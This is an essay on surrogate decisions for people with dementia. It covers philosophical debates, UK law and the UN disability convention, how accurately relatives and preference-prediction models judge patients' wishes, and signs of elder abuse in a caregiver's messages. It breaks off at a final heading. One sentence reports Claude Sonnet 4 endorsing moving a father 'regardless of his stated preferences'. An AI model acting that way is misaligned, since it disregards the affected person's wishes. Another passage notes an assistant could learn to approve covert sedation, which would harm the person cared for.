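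Dworkin supports this with the case of a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a refusal of blood transfusions that applies even if he later asks for one. If the man is competent when he pleads for blood, Dworkin would give it, because the plea is a new exercise of autonomy. But if an accident has temporarily deranged the man, and he will be appalled at the transfusion when he recovers, Dworkin thinks giving him blood would violate his autonomy, because someone who has lost the capacity for autonomy can't cancel a decision he made when he had it. Dworkin denies that the man's future regret explains the difference, since he would give blood to a competent man who was sure to regret it tomorrow.

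That comparison shows that regret is not enough to justify refusing a plea, but it doesn't show that regret is irrelevant. The deranged man will recover and have to live with what the doctors did, whereas Margo will never recover to object to the antibiotics. Dworkin accepts that his view has harsh results, since a patient's autonomy can require doctors to refuse treatment the patient now begs for. He allows that there may be other good reasons to treat the patient anyway.

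Rebecca Dresser proposes a standard of present best interests. She reasons that Margo can no longer value having controlled her future, so following the directive harms her greatly and gives her no present benefit. A later reply, *Dworkin on Dementia* (Dresser, 1995), argues that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. The same reasoning protects someone who once demanded every possible treatment and is now tormented by it.

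Dresser also uses Derek Parfit's theory that identity is a matter of degree. If few memories, beliefs or intentions connect the woman who signed the directive with the woman now in bed, the signer may have no more right than a stranger to decide for the patient. This version of the argument goes too far, because it would also weaken Margo's claim to her own savings. Dresser doesn't need it, since a person's interests can change greatly while she remains the same person.

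A standard based only on present experience can also be hard to accept. If a care home serves ham to a woman who was a vegetarian for fifty years, and she enjoys it, this standard implies that nobody has wronged her. Many families would disagree, and the sailor's boat helps explain why.

Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, accepts many of Dworkin's ideas but denies that people with dementia generally lose their critical interests and their capacity for autonomy. She distinguishes the ability to value something from the ability to act on that value. A woman in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may still believe in helping others but be too confused to work out how. Jaworska thinks that the woman's present values should guide her care, and that part of the surrogate's job is to help her act on them.

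It isn't clear that this argument protects Margo, because the student's description doesn't settle whether her painting matters to her as an achievement or is only pleasant. In the encyclopedia entry, Jaworska offers a further argument for people who may have lost the capacity to value. A few years of dementia can do only limited damage to the story of an otherwise successful life, while Margo's interest in surviving is vital and current. This seems right, and it doesn't require anyone to pretend the earlier wish has vanished.

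According to Byers's summary, the philosopher Jennifer Hawkins holds that something can be good for a person only if it improves her present experience or she values it at the time. On this view, respect for Margo's autonomy might be a reason to let her die, but nobody could honestly say that doing so was for her own good.

Dworkin's position is least convincing when following the earlier wish would lead to a contented person's death. It is much stronger when following the wish would do her little harm, as with the vegetarian. A surrogate can therefore give earlier wishes weight without treating them as binding, and should give them less weight the more that following them would hurt the person now. Jaworska's question about what the person still cares about is the most useful for a caregiver, because Ana can look for the answer by watching and listening to Ruth.

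### Two legal models

The Mental Capacity Act doesn't use the three-step order. It makes best interests the standard for everyone who lacks capacity and includes the person's wishes in it. The Act's official notes explain that it leaves best interests undefined because it covers such a wide range of decisions. Instead, section 4 gives a checklist. The person deciding must not rely merely on age, appearance, or a condition or behaviour that might lead others to make unjustified assumptions. She must consider all the relevant circumstances, including:

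- whether the person is likely to regain capacity, and when;
- how to help her take part in the decision as fully as possible;
- her past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything she wrote while she had capacity;
- the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced her, and anything else she would probably have considered.

Section 4(7) also requires the decision-maker, where practicable and appropriate, to consult anyone the person has named, anyone caring for her or interested in her welfare, and any attorney or court-appointed deputy. The decision-maker must take account of their views on what would be best for her, not what would suit them. The same duties bind an attorney, so even if Ruth had given Ana power over her welfare, Ana would normally have to consult Luis. The Act also requires decision-makers to consider whether something less restrictive of the person's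 rights and freedom would work as well.

The checklist does not rank past wishes above present ones, so it leaves the dispute between Dworkin and Dresser to whoever makes the decision. The main exception is a valid advance decision to refuse treatment, which binds doctors. Even that lapses if the person has done something "clearly inconsistent" with still holding to it. The Act doesn't specify whether the conduct of someone who has lost capacity, such as Margo's evident enjoyment of life, could count. American law was more explicit on this point when Dresser wrote in 1986. Many states let people revoke a living will by tearing it up, whatever their mental state.

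Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) recognises that disabled people have legal capacity, the standing to hold and exercise rights, "on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life". States must provide the support they need to exercise it, with safeguards that respect the person's "rights, will and preferences" and protect against conflicts of interest and undue influence. In General Comment No. 1 (2014), the UN committee that monitors the convention went further, saying that states should replace substitute decision-making with support and should not deny people legal capacity for failing a test of mental ability. On that reading, much of the Mental Capacity Act breaches a convention that the United Kingdom has ratified. The reading is contested. Article 12 does not expressly ban substitute decisions, and Australia and Canada both declared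 on ratification that they understood it to allow them in some circumstances.

Supported decision-making leaves the person in charge. Someone she trusts explains the options and helps her think them through and tell others what she has decided. A supporter might take Ruth to see the care home, bring back photographs and talk about it with her on several mornings. Under Ireland's Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015, in force since 2023, a person can appoint an assistant to help her decide or a co-decision-maker to decide jointly with her, and a court can appoint a representative if neither is enough.

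The obvious objection is that support fails in severe dementia. A man who no longer speaks or recognises his family can't choose between surgery and comfort care, however patiently someone explains them. Whoever "supports" him is making the decision, and calling it support could hide that power from scrutiny. The committee replies that after significant efforts to learn what he wants, others should act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of his best interests. He may still push away a spoon or relax when his wife holds his hand, and these reactions, along with his past, are evidence of what he wants.

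This reply gives good reason to keep looking for signs of what he wants after he has stopped speaking. But interpreting his will is very close to substituted judgment, with the same room for error and self-interest. The reply also doesn't settle Margo's case, where the signed directive may express her will and her enjoyment of life may express her preferences. For someone with severe dementia, it seems more honest to admit that another person is deciding and to require that person to show what evidence they used. Ruth's dementia is moderate, so the objection doesn't excuse Ana from providing the support.

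### Should Ruth move?

If Ruth can make this decision with help, her answer settles whether she moves. If she can't, the approaches direct Ana to different facts.

| Approach | What Ana would need to find out | What would support a move |
|---|---|---|
| Dworkin | Whether Ruth made her refusal with a condition like this in mind, and how much living at home mattered to her idea of her life | She was talking about something else, such as one bad care home |
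| Dresser | What Ruth's days and nights are like now, and what they would be like after a move | She is frightened or lonely at home and calmer in company |
| Jaworska | What Ruth still cares about | She cares most about people she would see more often there |
| Mental Capacity Act | All of these, along with Luis's view and the less restrictive options | Help at home has failed or can't meet her needs |
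| Article 12, as the UN committee reads it | What Ruth wants when someone helps her understand and express it | She agrees, or the best interpretation of her will favours it |

"Always said she would refuse" is serious evidence, because it suggests a settled view rather than a remark made after one bad visit. It is not an advance decision under the Mental Capacity Act, because such decisions cover only refusals of treatment. It may not meet Dworkin's test either, since people often reject care homes without imagining needing help every night. Ruth's reasons also matter a good deal, because daily visits might ease a fear that her children would abandon her, but no care home could meet a wish to die in the house where she raised them.

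A move also differs from Margo's case because nobody has to choose between Ruth's life and her earlier wishes. Ana can first try a paid carer at night or a day centre, and then perhaps a short stay in a care home, where she could see how Ruth eats, sleeps and behaves. A trial is fair to Ruth only if she can come back, so Luis shouldn't sell the house during it. From what Ana has written, Ruth's refusal is a good reason to try these alternatives before a permanent move, but it would not justify leaving her at home in serious danger or distress that no available help could relieve. Whether Ana's exhaustion should count as a reason in itself is a separate question, but her exhaustion does affect what care is available at home.

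### What an assistant should ask first

An assistant that tells Ana to move Ruth, or not to, would be guessing at most of this. Claude Sonnet 4 did something similar when it endorsed a family's plan to move a father "regardless of his stated preferences". Ana shouldn't have to complete a long questionnaire before she gets any help, however. The assistant can explain the options straight away, ask about immediate danger, and raise the other questions over several messages:

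- Is anyone in danger tonight, or does the decision have to be made by a particular date?
- What does Ruth say about moving now, in her own words? Has anyone asked her at her best time of day, with the choice explained simply?
- Has a professional assessed whether she can make this particular decision? An old diagnosis or a memory score doesn't answer that.
- Which country or state does she live in, and who has legal authority over her health, her money and where she lives? Has Ana seen the document?
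- Did Ruth leave anything in writing? When she said she would refuse, what was she afraid of, and did she picture needing this much help?
- What does she still enjoy or care about, and what upsets her at home?
- What help at home has the family tried, and what could they still try?
- What does Luis think would be best for Ruth, and who else knows her well enough to disagree with both of her children?

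## How accurately relatives and models judge what a person wants

When an assistant asks what Ruth fears, enjoys or would have chosen, Ana answers for her, so the value of the questions depends on how well Ana knows her mother. Relatives are usually right about each other's medical wishes, but they are wrong often enough to matter, and many are overconfident.

### Testing relatives with imagined illnesses

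By the time a surrogate has to decide, the patient usually can't confirm the answer, so researchers test pairs of people while both can still speak for themselves. They describe an illness that would leave the patient unable to decide, and ask him which treatments he would want. They separately ask his surrogate to predict his answers, and count the matches. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) gives an example in which the patient imagines that a stroke has left him in a coma, on a breathing machine and unlikely to wake, and says whether doctors should try to revive him if his heart stops.

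The same researchers had already reviewed 16 such studies in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). Across 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time.

Whether 68% is good depends on how predictable the patients' choices were. A study of 200 pairs, also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, asked about treatment for an acute stroke. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and nothing, surrogates were right 96% of the time. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so answering "yes" for everyone would have been more accurate. A statistic called kappa adjusts for agreement expected by chance, with 0 meaning chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Given how often each group said yes, 95.1% of the answers would have matched by chance, so kappa is (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. Kappa can be low despite high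 agreement when nearly everyone gives the same answer, but the 96% is still little evidence that the surrogates knew what their relatives wanted.

The method also treats what a healthy person says about an imagined coma as the correct answer, although he might feel differently if he became ill. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that surrogates do worse in real decisions, when they are grieving and under stress. More than 90% of the scenarios in their review concerned treatment to save or sustain life, whereas Ana's question is about a care home.

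*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) covers some of the same studies and later work. The median accuracy was 71%, and about half the studies reported between 64% and 75%. One study from Hong Kong is close to Ana's question because it asked about preferences for residential care. Caregivers of people with cognitive impairment predicted those preferences correctly 62.5% of the time, compared with 79.5% for other caregivers. Ana at least has Ruth's repeated statements to go on. But in another of the studies, adult children were less accurate than spouses, and families with more conflict were less accurate than families with little.

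### Whether appointment or conversation helps

In the studies that Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed, surrogates chosen by the patient predicted the patient's wishes no more accurately than next of kin did, though people often assume they would do better. This isn't very surprising, since a man may appoint his eldest daughter because she is calm in a crisis or lives nearby. A document naming Ana as Ruth's surrogate would be no evidence that Ana could predict Ruth's wishes.

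The evidence is mixed on whether discussing a person's wishes beforehand helps surrogates predict them. Shalowitz and colleagues found no improvement, while Clayton and colleagues list five studies in which planning or discussion was associated with better predictions. In one of these studies, of 300 pairs, a detailed conversation about end-of-life care was associated with 1.89 times the odds of a correct prediction, but people who have that conversation may already understand each other better. An analysis of 2,750 couples found that talking reduced how often surrogates said they were unsure, but not how often they were wrong.

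The content of a conversation may matter more than simply having one. In a 14-pair experiment that Clayton and colleagues include, eight surrogates watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia and six only heard a description. All eight who watched the video predicted their relative's preference correctly, compared with two of the other six. The sample is too small to establish much, but the result suggests that some errors arise because two people picture different things when they hear "advanced dementia".

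Relatives' confidence is only a rough guide to how well they know a person's wishes. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) studied 667 Swiss adults aged 50 and over whose partners had answered the same survey. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's end-of-life wishes rather well or very well. The share who got a preference exactly right ranged from 35% to 81%, depending on the question. Those who felt confident scored somewhat higher, but 42% of them were still wrong about whether choosing where to die was important to their partner. When a caregiver says "I know what Mum would want", an assistant can reasonably treat this as some evidence and then ask how they know.

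### Rating someone else's quality of life

A surrogate's view of what the care recipient would want often depends on how good the surrogate thinks her life is. The usual questionnaire in dementia research, the Quality of Life in Alzheimer's Disease scale, has 13 items on topics such as mood, memory, family and money. The person with dementia rates each item for her own life from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent), for a total between 13 and 52, and the caregiver fills in a matching version about her.

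On average, caregivers give the lower rating, and the gap tends to be wider when the caregiver is more burdened or depressed. Suppose Ruth's answers total 36 both last month and this month, while Ana's answers about Ruth fall from 31 to 27 after two weeks of broken nights. Anyone who saw only Ana's scores would conclude that Ruth's life had got worse.

Those associations don't prove that strain distorts the caregiver's judgement. A mother who is frightened every evening has a worse life and also exhausts her daughter, so the same symptoms could explain both the daughter's strain and her low rating. The care recipient's own rating isn't always reliable either, because dementia can leave someone unaware of what she has lost or unable to remember last week's fall. But quality of life depends partly on how life feels, which Ruth knows directly and Ana does not. It would be odd to treat Ruth's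 higher rating as a symptom of dementia just because it differs from Ana's.

Clayton and colleagues also describe a study of 235 pairs in which surrogates made more errors about treatment decisions when their ratings of quality of life differed more from the older person's. Several other studies in their review found that caregivers underestimate how much the care recipient's own values matter to her. In one of these, with 228 pairs, the underestimated values included who helps with her care, not being a burden, and taking part in social activities. A move to a care home would change similar things.

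Some trials, including NIDUS-Family, have relied on caregivers to rate the quality of life of the people they look after. A programme that improved caregivers' mood could raise these ratings without changing anything for the people in their care.

### What reaches the assistant

If Ana writes that her mother Ruth "has no life here any more", the assistant can't tell how much of this reflects Ruth's situation and how much reflects Ana's exhaustion. Any error in Ana's judgement will affect its advice, however fair-minded it tries to be. Asking Ana for more detail helps when she has left something out, but it doesn't remove a consistent bias, because twenty messages from a depressed caregiver may all be biased in the same way.

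Given the general pattern, the assistant could suspect that Ruth's life is better than Ana describes, but the pattern is an average, and Ruth may really be miserable. To find out, the assistant needs information that doesn't depend on Ana's judgement. The obvious source is Ruth's own words, ideally spoken to someone other than Ana. A day-centre worker could report whether Ruth joins in, and Luis may see her on better or worse days. A diary of what Ruth ate and when she laughed or cried would still come from Ana, but it would depend less on her opinion than a summary does.

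### Predicting from other people's answers

Some researchers think a computer could supply part of the missing information, which might make decisions more accurate and ease the emotional burden on surrogates. *Systematic Review* (Wendler and Rid, 2011) examined how making treatment decisions affects surrogates. It drew on 40 studies with 2,854 surrogates, according to HealthDay's *Proxy decision makers may have lasting emotional burden*, and found that they often suffer emotional effects for months and sometimes years. Meier and colleagues cite research in which surrogates who knew little of the patient's wishes were more distressed. A good prediction might therefore help the surrogate as well as the patient.

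The simplest proposal uses no information about the patient's personal values. In 2007, Shalowitz and colleagues tested a rule based on American opinion surveys. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if the chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate is at least 1%, and doesn't want it if the chance is lower. On scenarios from earlier studies, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. Both figures exceed 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier than most.

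That tie reflects poorly on surrogates, but it doesn't make them redundant, because the rule and the relatives may have been right about different people. The rule is always wrong about people who disagree with the majority, such as a devout man who wants treatment even in a permanent coma, but his wife may well know about his faith.

Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into the Patient Preference Predictor in 2014. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey a large population about their age, religion, health, attitudes and experiences, and about the treatment they would want in various scenarios. They would then fit a statistical model of which characteristics go with which preferences. A doctor would enter an incapacitated patient's details, and the model would give the probability that this patient would want, say, antibiotics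 for pneumonia.

In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) built a working version that predicts only whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. They used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. One model used demographic data, another used information likely to be in medical records, and a third added richer information about individual preferences. Accuracy reached 70.6%, and all three models were more accurate than the participants' partners.

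The model improves on guessing by less than its accuracy suggests. Meier and colleagues used the same Swiss survey, and 63.3% of their respondents wanted resuscitation. If the share was similar in the larger sample, answering "yes" for everybody would have been right about 63% of the time. Some of the model's lead over partners may also come from the survey's format, because partners could reply that they had no idea, while a model always gives an answer. The study of the larger sample shows that a model can match or beat a partner on one question, though its predictions about resuscitation were wrong for nearly three people in ten.

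### Predicting from a person's own words

Critics objected that a prediction based on age and religion treats the patient as a sample of her group. In 2024, Brian Earp, Wendler, Rid and others responded by proposing a personalised version. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) defends the proposal. The personalised version would be a language model trained further on material by or about one person, such as emails, blog posts, health records, questionnaires or recorded interviews. It would predict whether that person would have wanted a given treatment and could offer a reason. For example, it might point to a 1990 email in which a man wrote that he would never want to live unable to communicate, as a friend's father did after a stroke.

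Researchers would test such a system the same way they test relatives. They would put hypothetical questions to people who can still make their own decisions, then compare how often the model, the relatives and a population-based predictor matched the answers. Earp and colleagues also suggest studying people who are close to losing capacity, and those who later regain it.

It is less clear what the model should predict. A team that tried to build a resuscitation predictor wrote on a BMJ blog that it ran into this problem early, because the resuscitation status in a patient's notes may differ from the one he would have wanted. Earp and colleagues say the target should be the patient's deeper values, so if a woman refused an injection only because needles terrified her, the predictor should not give refusal as her preference. But the proposed test compares predictions with what people say they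 would choose, so a model that correctly discounted her fear of needles would be scored as wrong.

Tests so far give very different results:

- Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, gave GPT-4 sample answers from 50 synthetic patients, whose data they generated from the choices of real people with a history of cancer. With 28 sample answers per patient, it predicted new choices between two treatments about 70% of the time. In a separate experiment, accuracy was 53% with five samples and 64% with ten, after which it levelled off.
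- *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) studied people's moral choices about allocating kidneys. Giving language models 20 of a person's earlier choices produced little or no systematic improvement. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 choices was right 82% of the time, or 76% when people could also answer that they were undecided.
- NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. The project page gives neither the number of participants nor the difficulty of the choices. The tool is also meant to help people who can still decide think through their priorities, so they may partly be agreeing with its suggestions.

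Earp and colleagues rely heavily on a study in which Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and had a language model imitate them. Earp and colleagues suggest that accuracy of about 85% would be much better than most surrogates achieve. The comparison is misleading because Park's 85% is a share of people's own consistency. If someone repeats 80% of her own answers two weeks later, a model that scores 85% matches only 68% of her answers, which is the surrogates' average. The questions were also about social attitudes. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, adds that the model had access to each interview while it answered, whereas Earp and colleagues propose a different technique, training the model on the material.

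Current models may well learn more from fewer examples than GPT-4 did, but no model can infer a preference that the material contains no evidence of. Few people Ruth's age have left a record of twenty structured choices about care homes, and none of these systems has been tested on where a person with dementia should live.

### Objections to relying on a prediction

An accurate prediction is still not a decision by the patient. Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, argue that respecting a patient's autonomy requires engaging with the reasons behind her preferences, and that a language model can't do this. (Both later helped to build the Swiss predictor.) Earp and colleagues reply that it is useful to know whether a patient would want treatment even if nobody knows why, and that the tool would only inform the people deciding. The reply seems right on both points.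 Dworkin's objection to substituted judgment, that a guess is not a choice, applies to a wife's guess as much as to a computer's. The wife does have one advantage over the computer, since her husband may have wanted her to decide even if she got it wrong.

Other commentators have suggested that a model could draft an advance directive while the person still has capacity. She could then correct and sign it, which would turn the model's prediction into her own choice. This would help someone with a recent diagnosis more than it would help Ruth.

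Another worry is that the data may come from the caregiver. Earp and colleagues accept material that describes the patient as well as material she produced, and they would let surrogates refine the predictions. If Ana filled in a questionnaire about Ruth, the predictor would reproduce Ana's errors and present them as probabilities. Earp and colleagues answer similar doubts about social media posts by recommending several sources, with the person's prior consent where possible, and they note that people also present a polished version of themselves in advance directives. Using several sources reduces the problem only if some of them are independent of the caregiver.

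Marchegiani argues that if Ruth's emails state what she wants, her family should read them, and if they don't, the model's answer will reflect what people like her tend to want but be presented as her own view. But clues in many emails can together help predict what she wants, even if no single clue settles it. In the kidney study, the fitted network predicted new choices from 20 old ones, none of which stated the answer. However, those were tidy answers to similar questions, and a lifetime of emails is much messier.

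Marchegiani's alternative is attractive whether or not the dilemma holds. Software would search the person's own records for relevant statements and present them word for word, with the date, source and context, sorted by whether they support or oppose the treatment. Relatives and doctors would then judge them. An ordinary AI assistant could do something similar by asking Ana when Ruth last said she would refuse a care home, what her exact words were, and who else heard them.

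The hardest objection to answer is that people may defer to a model's prediction. Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues warn in *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* (Bioethics Today) that if a predictor performs well, surrogates and doctors might feel obliged, or even be legally obliged, to follow it when they believe something else would be better for the patient. They also doubt that a predictor would ease surrogates' distress. A daughter who goes against a prediction and then sees her mother suffer might feel worse than if she had never been shown the prediction.

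Earp and colleagues reply that families could decline to use the tool, unless the patient was known to want it, and would receive counselling if they used it. Surrogates and doctors would remain responsible for the decision. Earp and colleagues add that a disagreement could prompt a relative to explain her reasons, and perhaps to notice that money or her own needs had influenced her. Surrogates seem fairly open to the idea. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported it, though a common view was that surrogates should decide how to use the predictions. The other five would not use a predictor, because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests.

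At present levels of accuracy, a relative has little reason to defer to a model. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time and the relative 68%, the choice is yes or no, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the model is right in only about 52% of cases (0.70 × 0.32 = 0.224, out of 0.224 + 0.30 × 0.68 = 0.428). When they agree, they are right about 83% of the time (0.476 out of 0.572). Their mistakes probably overlap, since an unusual person is hard for anyone to predict, so they would be right somewhat less often than that when they agree. A prediction could still reassure a relative who had reached the same answer independently, but she would have to write down her view and her reasons before seeing it.

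## Recognising abuse and neglect in a caregiver's account

Ana can be wrong about what Ruth wants without harming her, but Ana's account may also describe harm that she may not recognise. In message (c), she writes that she locks Ruth's bedroom door at night. She gives no reason, and an assistant must judge from that one sentence whether Ruth is in danger. Peter, Devi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of the Dementia‐Perceived Abuse and Neglect Questionnaire*, point out that caregivers may not see an act as abusive if it has been normal at home for years.

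### What counts as elder abuse

*Health and social care staff's recognition of elder abuse* (Johansson, Sandberg and colleagues, 2024) uses a common definition of elder abuse as a single or repeated act, or a failure to act, that causes harm or distress to an older person within a relationship where she could expect trust. The caregiver doesn't have to mean any harm. One husband in the study accepted his wife's refusal to eat, apparently without realising that she no longer knew how to eat a meal, and the researchers counted this as neglect.

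They interviewed 39 Swedish professionals, including nurses, doctors, home helps and dentists, who described 101 abusive acts by relatives of people with dementia:

- Psychological abuse (48 acts) includes insults, threats, humiliation and isolation. One family had a picnic on the lawn while the grandfather lay in bed, and nobody had asked him whether he wanted to come.
- Neglect (23 acts) is a failure to meet needs such as food, hygiene or medical care that puts the person at serious risk.
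- Physical abuse (16 acts) includes hitting, but also restraint and the misuse of medication. One relative forced pills into her mother's mouth while her mother tried to spit them out.
- Financial abuse (14 acts) is the illegal, unauthorised or improper use of the person's money or property for someone else's benefit. One son was using his father's credit card in another city.
- Sexual abuse is any unwanted sexual contact or exposure. Nobody described a case, but Johansson and colleagues suspect that professionals may overlook it because they assume old people are asexual.

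These counts reflect what outsiders happened to notice, so they are a poor guide to how often each type occurs.

### Between poor care and abuse

Before the interviews, the professionals answered a questionnaire about John, who has dementia, and his wife, Ulla, who is struggling to look after him. They rated several things Ulla might do. The researchers, advised by an expert panel, had classified five of them as abusive.

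| What Ulla might do | Professionals who called it abusive |
|---|---|
| Ask their son to hold John down while she showers him | 78.4% |
| Push John back into his chair when he is hitting her | 63.2% |
| Lock him in the house while she goes shopping | 59.5% |
| Hide sedatives in his cereal or tea | 57.9% |
| Forbid television until he has washed | 7.9% |

None of the 38 people who completed the questionnaire identified all five examples as abuse. Johansson and colleagues treat this as a failure to recognise abuse, but some of it is reasonable disagreement. Their panel found the television example hard to classify, and the classification follows Swedish rules, under which a measure taken without a person's consent is coercion even if it protects them. Pushing away a man who is hitting you could be self-defence.

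A locked door is hard to judge because it may keep John from walking into traffic but would also trap him in a fire. The judgement also depends on the available alternatives. All 37 professionals who rated day care for John thought it was at least possibly useful, and 35 called it a good idea. Locking him in is harder to defend if Ulla could get day care than if she has asked for help and is still waiting. Restraint raises the same problem more directly. A chair that a man can't get out of may prevent a fall, but he may spend the afternoon struggling against it.

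Hiding medication takes away the person's chance to refuse it. A doctor may sometimes approve this for an essential medicine if the patient lacks capacity, but Ana would have a much weaker case for hiding a sedative mainly so that she could sleep. Nine of the 38 professionals nevertheless thought hiding John's sedatives was a good or possibly useful idea. An assistant trained on ordinary caregiving advice could easily have learned the same view.

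A caregiver who pays themselves from the care recipient's account may be acting fairly or stealing. A daughter who has given up her job may reasonably be paid if her mother agreed to it while she had capacity, or if someone with legal authority over the money approves it. If she takes the same amount without telling anyone, the bank statement may look the same. An assistant would need to ask who agreed to the payments, whether anyone keeps a record, and whether the mother still has enough for her own needs. The last question matters even when the payments are legal. In the Swedish study, a relative had cut one woman's shopping list to two clementines, an apple and a loaf of bread, and the home helps suspected that the family was protecting its inheritance.

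### How common abuse is

In a US telephone survey by Acierno and colleagues (2010), about 11% of older people living at home had experienced abuse or neglect in the past year. The survey covered people without substantial cognitive impairment, so it is a poor guide to people like Ruth. *Associations among Elder Abuse, Depression and PTSD in South Korean Older Adults* cites an average prevalence of 15.7% across 44 studies with 59,203 older people. It lists psychological abuse as the most common type worldwide (11.6%), followed by financial abuse (6.8%), neglect (4.2%), physical abuse (2.5%) and sexual abuse (0.9%). Some people experience more than one type.

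The rate appears to be much higher among people with dementia, but estimates depend heavily on what researchers count. Johansson and colleagues cite a review in which estimates ranged from 0.3% to 78.4%.

In a study published in the *BMJ* in 2009, Claudia Cooper and colleagues at University College London asked 220 people caring for a relative or friend with dementia about their own behaviour. The people they cared for lived at home and were new patients of psychiatric services. According to Medical Xpress' *'Abusive behavior' towards people with dementia by family carers is common* (2009), 52.3% of the caregivers reported some abusive behaviour in the previous three months and 33.6% reported "significant" abuse. Only three people (1.4%) reported significant physical abuse.

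The word "significant" is misleading. The questionnaire lists five psychologically abusive behaviours, including shouting and using a harsh tone, and five physically abusive ones. Caregivers score each from 0 (never) to 4 (all the time), and a single score of 2 ("sometimes") is enough to count as significant abuse. If Ana had shouted at Ruth once and answered "almost never", she would be among the 52.3%, and answering "sometimes" would put her among the 33.6% even if she had done nothing else. A caregiver who has hurt nobody can also score on one of the physical items, which asks whether she has been afraid that she might hit or hurt the person.

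Gill Livingston, one of the researchers, said the definition might need to change and suggested treating abuse as a spectrum. That seems right, since it would be unfair to call a third of these caregivers abusers. Serious abuse may still have been more common than the study found, because 99 of the 319 eligible caregivers refused or could not be contacted, and the researchers warned participants in the information sheet that serious harm could not be kept secret.

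### Burden as a risk factor

Caregivers under more strain tend to report more abusive behaviour. In the same group of 220, *The determinants of family carers' abusive behaviour to people with dementia* (2009) linked abuse to greater burden, longer hours of care and abuse by the care recipient. *Relation among Caregivers' Burden, Abuse and Behavioural Disorder in People with Dementia* also found that burden and abuse were correlated, and that abuse was more likely when someone in the middle stage of dementia was aggressive or irritable. Both studies assessed caregivers only once, so neither can establish that burden came before abuse.

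Cooper, Blanchard and colleagues (2010), in *Family carers' distress and abusive behaviour*, questioned 131 of the caregivers again a year later. The share reporting any abusive behaviour had risen from 48% to 62%, while the share reporting significant abuse had stayed at about a third. Abuse scores rose more among caregivers whose anxiety or depression had increased, and among those who had started with less paid help at home. These factors explained only about 13% of the differences in how scores changed. Burden at the start did not predict the change, but the researchers didn't measure burden again, so the study can't show whether abuse rises as burden does.

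Sleep may matter as well. Bennett, Browning and colleagues (2024), in *Caregiver Physical Health and Risk of Abuse and Neglect*, followed 453 caregivers who lived with a relative with dementia. On days when caregivers were more satisfied with their sleep than usual, their odds of physically aggressive behaviour were 23% lower. Better sleep may not be the whole cause, because a quarrel during the night could both disturb sleep and leave tempers short the next day.

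These findings are a good reason to help Ana with her nights, for Ruth's sake as well as her own. They don't make exhaustion evidence of abuse, since most exhausted caregivers presumably hurt nobody. Strain is also not the only explanation for abuse. Johansson and colleagues mention drug and alcohol use, mental illness and relationships that were abusive before the dementia began. An assistant that attributes every case to stress will recommend rest even to a man whose wife was afraid of him long before she developed dementia.

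### How professionals screen for abuse

The Caregiver Abuse Screen has eight yes-or-no questions for the caregiver, and four or more "yes" answers suggest possible abuse. According to *Description of the cross‐cultural process*, the wording avoids implying blame. Melchiorre, Di Rosa and colleagues (2017), in *Validation of the Italian Version of the Caregiver Abuse Screen*, tested it with 438 people caring for a relative with Alzheimer's disease, using correlations and checks on whether the questions fit together. Tests like these can show that a questionnaire is coherent, but they don't measure its sensitivity (the share of abuse cases it detects) or its specificity (the share of other cases it correctly clears), which are needed to decide what to do about a positive result.

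*Development and validation of the screening tool for identifying elder abuse* presents a newer and much blunter set of ten questions. Caregivers must say whether they have ever locked the person up, given her drugs that nobody prescribed, forged her signature or had sex with her without her consent. Ana would have to answer yes to the question about locking up. Direct questions may work well with caregivers who see nothing wrong in what they do, but a man who forges his mother's signature has an obvious reason to deny it.

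Doctors using the Elder Abuse Suspicion Index ask the older person five questions and add one observation of their own. When Yaffe and colleagues (2008) compared the index with assessments by social workers, its sensitivity was 47% and its specificity 75%, so it missed about half the cases and raised a suspicion about a quarter of the people the social workers thought were safe. It is meant for patients who can answer reliably, which may exclude Ruth.

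Caregivers' own accounts are better evidence of abuse than one might expect. Cooper and colleagues compared caregivers' reports with tools that assessors use to look for signs of abuse, and found that the caregivers' reports detected more. This is encouraging for assistants, which depend on such reports. An assistant can also ask about details that a questionnaire leaves vague. *Abusive episodes among home-dwelling persons with dementia and their informal caregivers*, a Norwegian survey, acknowledges that anonymous answers made it difficult to judge how severe an episode was or what had led to it.

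### What a text conversation leaves out

A professional who suspects abuse can look for physical evidence. One person in the Swedish study noticed bruises while taking a man's blood pressure. Hospital staff became suspicious when a patient's pressure ulcers healed on the ward, because this suggested that she could have had better care at home. In another case, professionals asked a woman what she wanted, but her daughter kept answering for her. When they asked the woman again, she looked at her daughter and didn't know what to say.

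None of this would appear in the daughter's messages. She might write that her mother wants to come home, but an assistant couldn't see the look. A photograph of a bruise would help a little, but the caregiver chooses what to photograph. Most importantly, an assistant can't talk to the older person alone. While Ana is out of the room, a nurse can ask Ruth whether anyone frightens her. If Ana types Ruth's answer, or sits beside her while Ruth speaks into the phone, the conversation isn't private.

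### Why most flags can be wrong

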